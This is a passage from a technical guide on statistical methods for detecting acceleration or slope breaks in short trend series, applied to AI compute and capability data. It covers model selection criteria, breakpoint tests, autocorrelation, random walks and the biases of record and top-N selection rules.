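These thresholds correspond to p-values for the t-test on *c*. With nine points and independent noise, a curve has a lower AIC than a straight line whenever the two-sided p-value is below 0.27, and a lower BIC whenever it is below 0.25. If growth were perfectly steady, AIC would still select a curve, bending up or down, in 27% of such series. AICc requires a p-value below 0.035, so the example's p-value of 0.048 passes the conventional 5% test but does not meet the AICc threshold.

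All three criteria use the same gain in fit, so they disagree only because their penalties differ. AICc is the most suitable here because the quadratic model has four parameters for nine points, but it favors the line only weakly. Its difference of 0.8 gives the line about 1.5 times as much support as the curve (exp(0.8/2)). It is reasonable to conclude that the series is too short to choose between the line and the curve, and an analyst who reports only AIC or BIC hides this.

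### Other accelerating curves

A quadratic assumes that the slope rises by the same amount every year. Other curves make different assumptions. On the log scale, three common ones are:

- Power law: *y* = *a* + *b*·*t*^*p*, with *p* above 1. If *p* is below 2, the slope keeps rising but by less each year.
- Exponential in the logarithm: *y* = *a* + *b*·e^(*kt*). The slope rises by the same percentage each year, so growth in raw units is doubly exponential.
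- Hyperbola: *y* = *a* + *b* / (*t*ₛ − *t*). The slope rises so fast that the curve reaches infinity at the finite date *t*ₛ, called a singularity.

An S-curve bends upward until its inflection point, then bends downward and levels off. If the logarithm of a quantity follows an S-curve, the trend accelerates on a log scale until the inflection point. If the quantity itself follows an S-curve in raw units, it starts as a steady exponential and then slows, so it never accelerates on a log scale. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve in raw units to METR's time horizons and argued that data alone cannot rule out either that curve or an exponential.

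The least-squares fits of these curves to the example series are below. The S-curve describes the logarithm, with its inflection point fixed at year 4. Every curve except the straight line has three adjustable coefficients.

| Curve | Sum of squared residuals | Value at year 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.60 | 5.9 |
| Two lines joined at year 2 | 0.35 | 7.1 |
| S-curve, inflection at year 4 | 0.31 | 6.1 |
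| Power law | 0.31 | 9.2 |
| Quadratic | 0.30 | 10.2 |
| Exponential in the logarithm | 0.28 | 15.7 |
| Hyperbola, singularity at year 8 | 0.28 | Infinite |

At the nine observed dates, the six bending curves differ by at most about 0.13 orders of magnitude, well below the residual noise of 0.22. The five smooth curves are within 1 point of each other on AIC, BIC and AICc. But by year 8 the quadratic is four orders of magnitude above the S-curve, and the hyperbola has no finite value.

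Any smooth curve looks like a parabola over a short enough span. Its expansion around the midpoint starts with a constant, a slope and a quadratic term. Whichever curve we fit, we can adjust these three terms to match the data. The fitted curves then differ only in their cubic and higher terms, which are small within the range of the data but dominate far outside it.

More data do not necessarily settle which curve is right. Vera-Valdés compared a quadratic with a gentler curve based on *t*·log *t*, using 56 years of monthly temperatures. With the linear trend removed, the two curved terms had a correlation of 0.97. BIC favoured the quadratic by 8 to 22 points, which is strong evidence by that measure, yet the confidence bands of the two projections overlapped at every date to 2050. Vera-Valdés also estimated the exponent from the data instead of fixing it. This avoids assuming the wrong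 shape but reduces precision, and fewer data sets then gave statistically significant evidence of acceleration.

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) rejected steady exponential growth for all six of their measures of data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of which went back to the nineteenth century. They could not tell whether a hyperbola, a double exponential or two joined exponentials fit best, because the BIC scores were too close. The hyperbolas implied singularities, but the dates were too uncertain to be meaningful.

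The best-known forecast from a hyperbola is about human population. In *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that population would approach infinity on 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two millennia. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the curve was based on 24 population estimates and was more accurate than many demographic projections in the 1970s and 1980s. From about 1993, population fell below the curve as birth rates declined. Neither the good fit nor two decades of good forecasts showed that growth would keep following the curve.

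Theory can suggest which shape to expect, but that shape may hold only for a time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a possible path for AI systems that help build their successors. On this path, progress is exponential while humans do all the research, then faster than exponential as each generation takes less time to build, then exponential again at a higher rate once that time reaches its minimum. An accelerating curve fitted to the middle phase would stop fitting as the growth rate approached its limit.

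### What a significant quadratic term does not show

A significant *c* is evidence against a straight line with independent noise, but it does not show that growth has been speeding up continuously. A single change of slope will also produce a significant *c* if it is large enough, because a bend at the midpoint is so similar to a parabola. Conversely, Vera-Valdés proves that a test for a break will wrongly find one in a smoothly curving series if the series is long enough.

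A one-off jump can have the same effect even if the slope never changes. An upward jump makes *c* positive if it comes in the second half of the series and negative if it comes in the first. A jump at the midpoint doesn't change *c*, because it makes the fitted curve steeper without bending it. The effect is largest about four-fifths of the way through. With the dates of the example series, a perfectly steady trend that jumps by 0.8 OOM between years 3 and 3.5 gives *c* = 0.12, almost the same as the 0.126 estimated from the actual values. An analyst who suspects a jump, for example because a new type of model arrived, should include one in the model before testing for curvature.

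Growth may have sped up even if *c* is small or negative. *Don't estimate acceleration by fitting a quadratic* (2012), a post on the climate-science blog RealClimate, gives an invented example in which the rate of sea-level rise increases from 1 to 3 mm a year over a century. The rate stays near 2 mm a year for several decades in the middle, dipping slightly, and the fitted quadratic term is negative. That term depends most on the growth rates about three-tenths of the span before and after the midpoint, and in this example the later of those rates is slightly lower than the earlier one. The rates at the very ends have almost no effect on the term, because a rate that has only just risen has had little time to change the level.

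The post recommends looking instead at how the rate changes over time. *Detecting sea-level hazards*, from the US Geological Survey (USGS), likewise found that methods which slide a regression window along the series are more robust than a single quadratic, particularly when the acceleration varies. In the example series, the slopes in successive windows of five points are 0.56, 0.62, 0.70, 0.82 and 0.98 OOM a year. The smoothness of this rise is weak evidence of acceleration, because neighbouring windows share four of their five points and would have similar slopes even if the values were mostly noise. Each slope also has a standard error of about 0.14, a third of the total rise from the first window to the last.

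## Looking for a break at an unknown date

A quadratic term can show that a series bends, but not when. If growth changed at one moment, the analyst can estimate the date by fitting a change of slope at every possible date and keeping the date that fits best. This method is called segmented regression, or joinpoint regression in medical statistics. The fitting is easy, but it is harder to correct the result for the search over dates.

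### Fitting joined lines at every candidate date

The model is the one used earlier for a bend at year 2, with the breakpoint τ now unknown:

*y* = *a* + *b*·*t* + *c*·max(0, *t* − τ)

For any given τ, this is an ordinary regression with three coefficients. A grid search fits the joined lines at each candidate date and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared residuals. The example series has seven interior dates. The F statistic compares each pair of joined lines with the single straight line, whose sum of squared residuals is 0.603.

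| Breakpoint (year) | Sum of squared residuals | Slope before | Slope after | F | Uncorrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.424 | −0.25 | 0.82 | 2.53 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 1.80 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 | 0.360 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 4.06 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.354 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 4.22 | 0.09 |
| 2.5 | 0.303 | 0.55 | 1.15 | 5.95 | 0.051 |
| 3 | 0.373 | 0.63 | 1.31 | 3.70 | 0.10 |
| 3.5 | 0.301 | 0.66 | 2.05 | 6.02 | 0.0495 |

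The best break date is year 3.5, with a p-value just under 0.05, but only one observation comes after it. The second line runs from the first line to that observation, and its slope of 2.05 OOM a year means growth of 112 times a year. This growth rate is arbitrary, because the second line can pass exactly through the last point from any breakpoint between year 3.5 and year 4, so all of these breakpoints fit equally well. With the break at year 3.75, growth after it would be about 2,800 times a year.

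The F of 6.02 is the square of 2.45, the number of standard errors by which the ninth point exceeded the line through the first eight, so the search has found the same high final value again. A break at year 2.5 fits almost as well and is more plausible, since three points lie beyond it and growth rises from 3.5 to 14 times a year.

### Muggeo's iterative method

A grid search becomes slow when there are several breakpoints or many observations. Muggeo (2008) also points out that the standard errors of the slopes may be too small if the analyst then treats the chosen date as known. Muggeo's method, first published in 2003 and available in the R package "segmented", estimates the breakpoint and the slopes together.

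The method starts from a guess for the breakpoint and fits a line on each side of it, without requiring the lines to meet. It then moves the guess to the date at which the two lines cross, and repeats. In the regression, an extra term with coefficient γ measures the gap between the lines at the current guess, and the update is

new guess = old guess + γ / *c*

When the gap is close to zero, the lines meet at the guess and the method stops.

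In the example series, the result depends on the starting guess. Starting from year 1.5, the method settles at year 1.78, and from year 3 it settles at 3.47. From year 2 it moves to 2.55, then 2.37, then 2.55 again, and never settles, because the best fit in that region is a bend exactly at the year 2.5 observation. Muggeo describes the same kind of alternation in data on plant growth and suggests shrinking the steps or stopping at the best value reached.

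Each of these stopping points is a local optimum, which is better than nearby dates but may not be the best overall. Muggeo therefore recommends trying several starting guesses, and newer versions of the package restart the search from bootstrap samples. For one break in a short series, a grid search is simpler and always finds the best of the dates it tries.

### Joined lines or lines with a jump

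In segmented regression, the lines must meet at the break. Economists more often allow a full break, in which both the slope and the level can change. Lund and Shi (2025), in *Single Changepoint Procedures*, add a third model for series with trends, in which the level jumps but the slope stays the same.

Whether the two fitted lines must meet at the break can change the answer. If the fit to the example series may jump as well as bend, the best split puts the last two points on their own line. The sum of squared residuals is then 0.300, hardly lower than with joined lines, and the extra coefficient reduces F to 2.5. The p-value is 0.17 even before correcting for the search over break dates.

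Joined lines give a more powerful test when the level really is continuous, but they turn part of any jump into extra slope. *Changepoint Detection* (2021) fitted both joined lines and models that allowed jumps to the long temperature record for central England. The joined lines had a break in 1973, but their BIC was much worse than that of the models with jumps. When joined lines were fitted to a shortened version of the record, they had no break. The paper notes that jumps are physically expected in a record from a single station, since stations move and instruments change. An AI index may also jump when its set of benchmarks changes, so it makes sense to fit both versions and see whether the acceleration appears in both.

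### Why the usual p-value is wrong

The usual theory for testing a coefficient assumes that every other parameter in the model has a true value that the data can estimate. If growth is steady, the breakpoint τ has no such value, because *c* is zero and every τ gives the same straight line.

The search also uses the largest of several test statistics, which raises the false positive rate, as Christiano's simulations showed. The increase is smaller than it would be with seven independent tests, because neighbouring dates give similar fits. In the example series, the statistics for neighbouring dates have correlations between 0.84 and 0.93.

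Those correlations are enough to bound the false positive rate. If the noise is independent and normal, between 15% and 20% of steady nine-point series would have at least one date with a p-value below 0.05, the same rate that three or four independent tests would give. Muggeo reports false positive rates three to five times the nominal level for the standard test.

Climate researchers made this mistake for years. In 2002, Lund and Reeves showed that the two-line methods then in use found too many changepoints, according to an abstract that the British Antarctic Survey reproduces with code for their revised test.

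### Four ways to correct for the search

All four corrections compare the largest statistic from the search with a higher threshold, but each obtains that threshold differently.

**Davies's bound.** In 1987 Robert Davies published an upper bound on the p-value, calculated from the statistics themselves. Let *M* be the largest of the statistics *c* / (standard error of *c*), and let *V* be the sum of the absolute changes in this statistic from each date to the next. For a one-sided test, in the form Muggeo gives,

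p-value ≤ Φ(−*M*) + *V* · exp(−*M*²/2) / √(8π)

Φ is the normal distribution function. The first term is the ordinary p-value. The second term corrects for searching over many dates, and it grows with *V* because a statistic that varies a lot from date to date has more chances to be large. In the example, *M* is 2.45 and *V* is 2.39. Doubling the bound for a two-sided test gives 0.061, compared with 0.014 without the correction.

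Both numbers are too low for nine points, because the formula assumes that each statistic has a normal distribution. *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative* (Davies, 2002) extended the results to linear models with an unknown noise level. The "segmented" package uses this version for ordinary regressions. Its manual, *Regression Models with Break-Points / Change-Points Estimation (with Possibly Random Effects)* (Muggeo, 2024), recommends it for small samples.

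**The largest-F test.** In 1993, Donald Andrews worked out how the largest F statistic behaves in long series with no break. The significance threshold depends on how many coefficients may change and how much of the series the analyst searches. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, recalculated the thresholds from 100,000 simulations after a reader found an error in the original table. For eight changing coefficients, the original thresholds gave a false positive rate of about 8% instead of 5%.

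These thresholds do not apply to trend lines, because the theory behind them excludes explanatory variables that grow steadily, as time does. Lund and Shi derived thresholds for joined trend lines, which are squared in the table so that they can be compared with F.

| Part of the series searched | 5% threshold, one coefficient changes (Andrews) | 5% threshold, joined trend lines (Lund and Shi) |
|---|---|---|
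| All but 10% at each end | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| All but 5% at each end | 9.7 | 7.1 |

For a single date fixed in advance, the large-sample threshold is 3.8. The example's 6.02 is below every value in the table. Large-sample thresholds are also too low for nine points, which leave only six degrees of freedom. The F threshold is then 6.0 for one fixed date and nearly 14 for a search over all seven dates.

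**The permutation test.** Kim, Fay and colleagues (2000) developed this test for trends in cancer rates, and it is built into the joinpoint software of the US National Cancer Institute. National Cancer Institute's *Permutation Test Details* sets out the steps:

1. Fit the simpler model, here the straight line, and the model with a break at its best date.
2. Divide the first sum of squared residuals by the second. In the example, this ratio is 0.603 / 0.301 = 2.0.
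3. Shuffle the residuals from the straight line and add them back to the line, which gives an artificial series without a break.
4. Search this series for its own best break and calculate the same ratio.
5. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose ratio is at least as large as the real one.

The test accounts for the search over break dates because each artificial series goes through the same search as the real one. It does not require normally distributed noise, but the basic version assumes that the residuals are independent, because shuffling destroys any tendency of neighbouring residuals to be alike.

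**Simulation from the fitted line.** The analyst can also draw new noise from a chosen distribution, add it to the fitted straight line and run the search on each simulated series. With independent normal noise, the distribution of the largest F does not depend on the line's intercept or slope or on the size of the noise, so errors in estimating them do not affect it. This makes simulation especially useful for short series. The simulated series can also reproduce uneven spacing of dates or any other feature that the analyst can describe. *Testing Parameter Stability* (O'Reilly and Whelan, 2005) found that Andrews's thresholds perform poorly when the explanatory variables are highly persistent or the scatter changes over time, and that bootstrap thresholds performed well in a wide range of such cases.

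Given the correlations between the seven statistics, the corrected p-value for the example series is between 0.15 and 0.20. If the analyst had decided in advance to count only increases in slope, it would be half that, 0.08 to 0.10. Either way, a steady series could easily produce a break that looks this significant.

### Trimming and minimum segment length

Trimming means excluding dates near the ends of the series from the search. A break near an end leaves only one or two points on one side, and a line can fit those almost perfectly whether or not the trend changed, so searching there can produce false breaks. Lund and Shi show that without trimming, the largest statistic grows towards infinity as the series gets longer, even if there is no break.

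Analysts commonly exclude the first and last 15% of observations from the search for a break. In a series of nine, that is 1.35 points at each end, so a minimum number of points per segment is a clearer rule. A line fits any two points exactly, so two points provide no information on scatter. Three per segment is therefore a sensible minimum for fitting separate lines, though it is still very few.

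A narrower search needs a smaller correction. In the example, year 2.5 becomes the best date as soon as the rule excludes year 3.5.

| Minimum number of points beyond the break on each side | Dates searched | Best date | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3.5 | 0.15–0.20 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.12–0.14 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | about 0.09 |

The analyst must choose the trimming rule before looking at the data. Otherwise the choice of rule becomes another search, and the p-value of 0.09 is too low. Trimming also delays the detection of recent accelerations, because a rule that requires three more observations after a break cannot detect one until they arrive.

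### More than one break

A long series may change slope several times. The econometricians Bai and Perron published the standard method for finding several breaks in 1998. For each number of breaks, it finds the set of dates that minimises the total sum of squared residuals. To avoid trying every combination of dates, the analyst can calculate the fit of each possible segment once and reuse the results. A sequence of tests then checks whether one break is better than none, two better than one, and so on, with thresholds that allow for the search at each step.

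The joinpoint software works similarly, with a permutation test at each step. The user sets the minimum and maximum number of breaks, according to *Joinpoint trend analysis software*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Kim and colleagues use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false positive rate among the tests.

Another approach replaces the tests with a penalty. The analyst minimises

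total misfit + β × (number of breaks)

where β is the price of adding a break. PELT, an algorithm published by Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley in 2012, finds the exact minimum quickly by discarding candidate dates that can no longer be part of the best solution. Its speed matters for series with thousands of points. With a dozen, any computer can try every combination, and the result depends on β. The standard version of PELT also treats each segment separately, so it allows jumps and does not fit joined lines.

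BIC is a common way to set the penalty, and Muggeo suggests it for choosing the number of breaks. A break adds two parameters to the straight line, the change of slope and the date. In the example series, the gain in fit is 6.3 and the BIC penalty is 4.4, so the model with a break has the lower BIC, by 1.9. The straight line has the lower AICc, by 12.9. BIC is much too lenient here, because with nine points it would select a break in somewhere between 26% and 35% of perfectly steady series. Nine observations are too few for a model with two breaks, which has seven parameters, including the noise level, and a small-sample correction of 112 points in its AICc.

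### Bayesian change-point models

Bayesian methods give a probability for each number of breaks instead of selecting one. Martinez-Beneito, García-Donato and Salmerón (2011) argue in *A Bayesian Joinpoint regression model with an unknown number of break-points* that this is an advantage when data are scarce. The permutation test adds a break only if the improvement is significant, so with uninformative data it tends to return the simplest model. They prefer a result that shows when several models are about equally plausible.

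The drawback is that the analyst must supply prior probabilities. Martinez-Beneito and colleagues name the priors' strong influence on the result as one of the approach's two main difficulties, along with computation. The prior on the number of breaks sets how likely a break is before anyone sees the data. The prior on the size of the slope change matters just as much. If it allows enormous changes, it spreads probability over many values that fit the data badly, which makes the model with a break less probable.

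The next table shows the results of applying a simple model of this kind to the example series. The model allows at most one break and gives each of the seven dates the same prior probability. It assumes that the change of slope is normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 OOM a year in one version and about 5 in the other.

| Probability of a break before seeing the data | After, if changes of about 0.5 are typical | After, if changes of about 5 are typical |
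|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 11% |
| 50% | 63% | 34% |
| 80% | 87% | 67% |

The nine values multiply the odds of a break by 1.7 in one case and by 0.5 in the other. Neither factor is large, so the answer depends mostly on what the analyst believed at the start. The absurdity of a 5 OOM a year change in training compute is a good reason to prefer the narrower prior, but software defaults are often wide to look neutral. A Bayesian result for a short series is hard to interpret unless the analyst reports the priors and shows the results under others.

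### How uncertain the date is

Software reports the best-fitting breakpoint as a precise date, often to the month. The date is usually the least certain part of the result. Near a bend, the two lines are close together, so moving the breakpoint a little barely changes the fit. The uncertainty in the date is the uncertainty in the vertical gap between the lines at the bend, divided by the change of slope. For evenly spaced points with a break a fraction *f* of the way through, this gives approximately

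standard error of the date = 2σ / (|*c*| × √(*n* × *f*(1 − *f*)))

For a break in the middle of the series, the standard error of the estimated break date is 4σ / (|*c*|√*n*), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *c* is the change in slope and *n* is the number of points. If the noise is 0.25 OOM and the slope rises from 0.5 to 1.0 OOM a year, nine points give a standard error of 0.67 years, or eight months. Dating the break to within a month either way with 95% confidence would take about 2,200 points. Covering a longer period helps only if it adds points, because the formula does not depend on the length of the period.

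For the break at year 2.5 in the example series, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.6 years and a 95% interval from year 1.4 to year 3.6. This interval is too narrow, because the formula assumes that the estimated date has a normal distribution, which according to Muggeo is reliable only for clear-cut kinks. A safer interval includes every date whose fit is not significantly worse than the best one. In the example, this excludes a date only if its sum of squared residuals exceeds 0.70. Even the straight line has a sum of only 0.60, so the interval covers the whole series. If there was a break, the Bayesian model with the narrower prior raises the probability of year 2.5 from 14% to only 22% and leaves every other date with at least 9%.

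The date of a break can be uncertain even when the break itself is beyond doubt. In 174 annual global temperatures from 1850 to 2023, Lund and Shi found a roughly tenfold increase in the warming rate, with a test statistic of 18.8 against a threshold of 2.7. The estimated date still depended on the form of the model. It was 1970 when the fitted lines had to meet at the break and 1976 when they could jump.

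An analyst can show the uncertainty in the break date by repeating the whole search in each bootstrap sample and plotting all the resulting dates. In a series like the example, the dates may form separate clusters, and their average would then fall where few of the samples put the break. The uncertainty matters most when someone uses the date to identify a cause. Epoch AI's best-fitting break in the ECI, in April 2024, came five months before the first reasoning models, but that gap can rule them out as the cause only if the error in the date is well under five months.

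## When the noise is not independent and the data are selected

The p-values for the example series assume that each point's deviation from the trend is independent of its neighbours' and that the nine points fairly represent the models released. AI series usually violate both assumptions.

### Autocorrelation and effective sample size

A chip shortage can hold back several models in a row, and their low values then repeat one piece of information instead of supplying several. The lag-one correlation *r* measures such autocorrelation by comparing each miss with the next. If the correlation shrinks by a factor of *r* with each further step, standard errors in a long series grow by roughly

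√[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)]

Equivalently, *n* correlated points contain about as much information as *n*(1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*) independent points, a number called the effective sample size. The table applies this rule to the quadratic term in the example series.

| Lag-one correlation | Standard error multiplied by | Effective number of points | p-value of the quadratic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 9.0 | 0.048 |
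| 0.1 | 1.11 | 7.4 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 1.36 | 4.8 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 3.0 | 0.20 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, too small to see on a chart of nine points, raises the p-value above 0.05. The rule overcorrects somewhat for a parabola fitted to so few points. An exact calculation for *r* = 0.3 gives a standard error about 1.27 times as large and a p-value of 0.10. Part of the increase in the standard error is needed because the curve fits some of the correlated noise, which leaves residuals smaller than the actual noise.

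Positive autocorrelation widens the correct interval around the estimated acceleration without biasing the estimate up or down. An analyst who ignores it will therefore report too many accelerations and too many slowdowns.

### Why nine points cannot determine *r*

In the example series, the residuals from the parabola alternate in sign at all nine dates, and their lag-one correlation, *r*, is −0.82. Using that value in the formula would cut the standard error by more than two-thirds and the p-value to 0.0002. This result is not credible because nine points are too few to estimate *r* precisely. Even with independent noise, the estimate has a standard error of about 1/√*n*, which gives a 95% range of roughly ±0.65 for nine points.

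The estimated correlation is also biased downwards, because fitting a curve through the middle of the points forces the residuals above and below it to balance. With independent noise, the residuals from a parabola fitted to nine evenly spaced points have an average lag-one correlation of −0.33. If the true correlation is 0.3, the average estimate is still only about −0.2. Kejriwal and Perron, in *A sequential procedure to determine the number of breaks in trend*, warn that the bias can be serious, especially when the true correlation is close to 1.

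Pooling many series only partly removes the uncertainty about autocorrelation. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, analysed the unit costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, in yearly series of 8 to 79 points. Their estimates of the autocorrelation parameter for yearly cost changes ranged from −1 to 1 across technologies. They considered these estimates too unreliable to use individually, so they chose one value for all technologies, but that value depended on the method. Averaging the estimates gave 0.25, while matching the size of actual forecast errors required 0.63.

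An unmodelled bend can also look like autocorrelation, because both leave runs of points on the same side of a straight line. Doornik (2022), in *Testing for Breaks in Trends with an Application to Fertility*, notes that a correction for correlated noise may treat a neglected change of trend as autocorrelation even when the noise is independent. The interval is then wider than it should be, which can hide a real acceleration. For a series as short as the example, showing the p-value for several plausible values of *r* is better than correcting it with an estimated *r*.

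### A fixed line or a random walk

Autocorrelation has an extreme form in which shocks never fade. Farmer and Lafond contrast two models of steady exponential progress, here with *y* as the logarithm of the quantity and μ as its average growth per step:

fixed line: *y*ₜ = *y*₀ + μ*t* + *e*ₜ

random walk with drift: *y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

In the first model, a shock *e* affects one point and the series then returns to its line. A laboratory that happens to train one unusually large AI model causes this kind of shock. The second model has no fixed line, so a shock *n* shifts every later point. A new generation of data centres causes this kind of shock because it raises the compute of all later AI models.

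Under a random walk, the best estimate of growth is the average step. The steps between the first and last observations add up to the difference between them, so only those two points matter:

estimated growth per step = (last value − first value) / *m*

standard error = *K* / √*m*

Here *m* is the number of steps and *K* is the standard deviation of a single step. The example series has eight half-yearly steps, ranging from −0.1 to 1.0 OOM, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The standard error is therefore 0.44 / √8 = 0.15 OOM per half-year, or 0.31 OOM per year.

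| Result for the example series | Scatter around a fixed line | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated growth (OOM a year) | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Standard error | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 95% interval | 0.57 to 0.93 | 0.05 to 1.50 |
| The same interval as growth per year | 3.7 to 8.5 times | 1.1 to 32 times |
| Change of slope at year 2 | 0.51 (p = 0.09) | 0.45 (p = 0.51) |

The same nine values give an interval four times as wide and no longer provide evidence that the slope changed. Observing more often between the same two dates would narrow the interval for a fixed line but not for a random walk. Doubling the length of the series at the same rate of observation divides the standard error by 2.8 for a fixed line and by only 1.4 for a random walk.

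Random walks often look curved because each shock shifts the level permanently, so a few shocks in the same direction can look like a new trend. If an analyst fits a parabola to nine points from a random walk with constant drift, the textbook standard error of the curvature is too small by a factor of about two. By a rough calculation, one in four such series would show statistically significant curvature, upward or downward, at the 5% level.

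The example series looks more like scatter around a line than a random walk. Its steps alternate between small and large, with a lag-one correlation of −0.66. Scatter around a line would give about −0.5, and a random walk about zero. But with only eight steps, the margin of error on that correlation is about 0.7, too wide to rule out either model. Farmer and Lafond's series were often only 15 or 20 points long, and they considered most of them too short for a formal test of which model is right.

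Farmer and Lafond compared forecasts from a random walk and a fixed line. For each past date, they used the previous five yearly changes to predict costs up to 20 years ahead, which gave more than 6,000 forecasts. On average the random walk forecast better, especially over short periods. But a random walk with independent steps predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones, so they had to add positive correlation between steps. Their data are costs, not compute or capability, and AI series may well mix lasting and temporary shocks. Still, their results make it hard to defend independent scatter around a fixed line as the only model for a technology trend.

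### Tests that hold under either kind of noise

If an analyst knew that the noise was a random walk, they could work with the steps between consecutive values, since a change in the slope of the series is a change in the average step. But Kejriwal and Perron point out that tests on steps perform very poorly when the noise is instead scatter around a line. Taking differences doubles the variance of independent noise and discards the information in the levels.

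Perron and Yabu (2007), in *Testing for Shifts in Trend with an Integrated or Stationary Noise Component*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2009, designed a test for analysts who do not know which kind of noise they have. Kejriwal and Perron describe how it works:

1. Fit the trend with a break at a candidate date and estimate the autocorrelation from the residuals.
2. Raise the estimate to offset its downward bias.
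3. If the result is close enough to 1, set it to exactly 1, the value for a random walk.
4. Subtract that multiple of the previous observation from each observation, transform the trend terms in the same way, and fit again. With a value of 1, this amounts to working with steps.
5. Test the change of slope in the transformed data. If the date is unknown, combine the statistics from all candidate dates in an average that gives large ones more weight.

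Step 3 makes the test behave correctly under a random walk, and the averaging in step 5 gives it almost the same threshold whether the noise is scatter around a line or a random walk. In Kejriwal and Perron's extension to several breaks, with a tenth of the series trimmed at each end, the 5% threshold for a second break is 2.32 for scatter around a line and 2.41 for a random walk, and the analyst uses the larger. Perron and Chun (2011) found in *Comparisons of Robust Tests for Shifts in Trend* that this test had more power overall than another test that also allows for both kinds of noise.

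Doornik proposed a simpler alternative that takes the larger of two statistics, one from the levels and one from the steps. The next table gives false positive rates from Doornik's simulations of series with 100 points and no break. Each test looked for a change of slope at an unknown date, with a nominal false positive rate of 5%. Robust standard errors are the usual remedy in statistical software. They estimate the correlation of the residuals over several steps and enlarge the standard error accordingly.

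| Lag-one correlation of the noise | No correction | Robust standard errors | Perron and Yabu's test | Doornik's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 7.4% | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.5 | 41.3% | 9.2% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| 0.9 | 91.4% | 23.3% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 1 (random walk) | 97.7% | 46.7% | 8.6% | 11.4% |

Robust errors remove most of the extra false positives caused by moderate correlation, but when the noise is a random walk, tests that use them still find a false break in almost half of the series. The two specialised tests keep the false-positive rate much closer to 5%, but they are less likely to detect a real break. Doornik simulated series of 60 points with one real break, at which the slope per step changed by half the standard deviation of a shock. The new test found the break in every series with independent noise but in only 43% of those with a random walk.

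All these figures come from series far longer than the example. Perron and Yabu's test sets the correlation to 1 whenever the corrected estimate exceeds 1 − 1/√*n*. The cut-off is 0.9 with 100 points but 0.67 with nine points. With nine, the choice between two very different models would therefore depend on an estimate with a margin of error of 0.65.

Another common remedy, the block bootstrap, draws blocks of consecutive residuals instead of single ones, so it preserves correlation within each block but not between blocks. Each block must be longer than the correlation lasts, and the series must contain many blocks. Nine residuals divide into three blocks of three, which can form only 27 different artificial series. With a longer series, the method is useful for moderate correlation, but no arrangement of residuals around a fitted line can reproduce a random walk.

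### Record series

A record series keeps only the models that beat all earlier ones. This filter is reasonable because the frontier matters more than the average model, but it changes the statistics of the series. Each value must exceed the one before, so the points depend on each other even if the models do not. The filter also favors overestimates, because a model with an inflated score is more likely to set a record, and it then keeps out later models that are better but score lower.

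Records can rise without any progress. If 100 models come from an unchanging distribution, about five will set records on average. Most of these come early, since the first model is always a record and each new record is harder to beat. A record series therefore tends to climb too steeply at the start, which hides a later acceleration.

A rise in the number of releases can also make the record series appear to accelerate. Suppose the compute of new models varies around the field's average with a standard deviation of 0.5 OOM. The largest of five models released in a half-year is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the field's average, and the largest of twenty is 1.87 above it. If the number of releases rises from five to twenty, the record gains an extra 0.35 OOM, a factor of more than two, although the typical model is growing no faster than before. Spread over two years, this adds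 0.18 OOM a year to the slope of the record series. On a steady trend of 0.7 OOM a year, that produces a spurious slope ratio of 1.25.

Only a surge in releases has this effect. If the number of releases doubles at regular intervals, each doubling adds slightly less than the last: 0.38 standard deviations from five to ten models, 0.33 from ten to twenty and 0.29 from twenty to forty. The record series is then steeper throughout but bends slightly downwards.

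The record rule removes the values at years 0.5 and 1.5 from the example series, because each is lower than the one before. The estimated acceleration barely changes, from 0.25 to 0.24 OOM per year per year, but the p-value rises from 0.048 to 0.09 because only seven points remain. Both deleted points come from the slower first half. Records are generally more frequent when growth is fast, so fast periods get more weight in the fit. A complete stall produces no points, so the fitted line continues at its old slope. Anyone who uses a record series should therefore also report how long the latest record has stood.

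### Top-N rules and unusual models

Keeping the largest *N* models at each date gives more points and makes the result less sensitive to any one model. In 2024 Epoch AI defined frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. The choice of ten hardly affected the result, as growth between 2010 and May 2024 was 5.2 to 5.4 times a year for every *N* from 5 to 20.

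The kind of rule mattered much more. Epoch AI's earlier definition kept models at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average within a two-year window. On the same data, it gave growth of 3.7 times a year (90% interval 3.4 to 4.0), while the top-ten rule gave 5.3 (90% interval 4.9 to 5.7). On a log scale, the slopes differ by a factor of 1.27. The intervals do not overlap because each covers only the uncertainty that remains after the analyst has chosen a rule. Comparing an old growth rate with a new one requires the same rule for both, because a change of rule may look like an acceleration.

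Even a fixed selection rule can sample a different part of the field as the field changes. In the data from Epoch AI's database of notable models used in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), the number of new models within one order of magnitude of the frontier was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. When many laboratories train large models, the tenth-largest model moves closer to the largest, and a top-ten rule discards models it would once have kept. The average of the selected models then moves closer to the frontier, which temporarily steepens the trend and can look like an acceleration. When fewer laboratories train large models, the reverse effect can hide a real acceleration.

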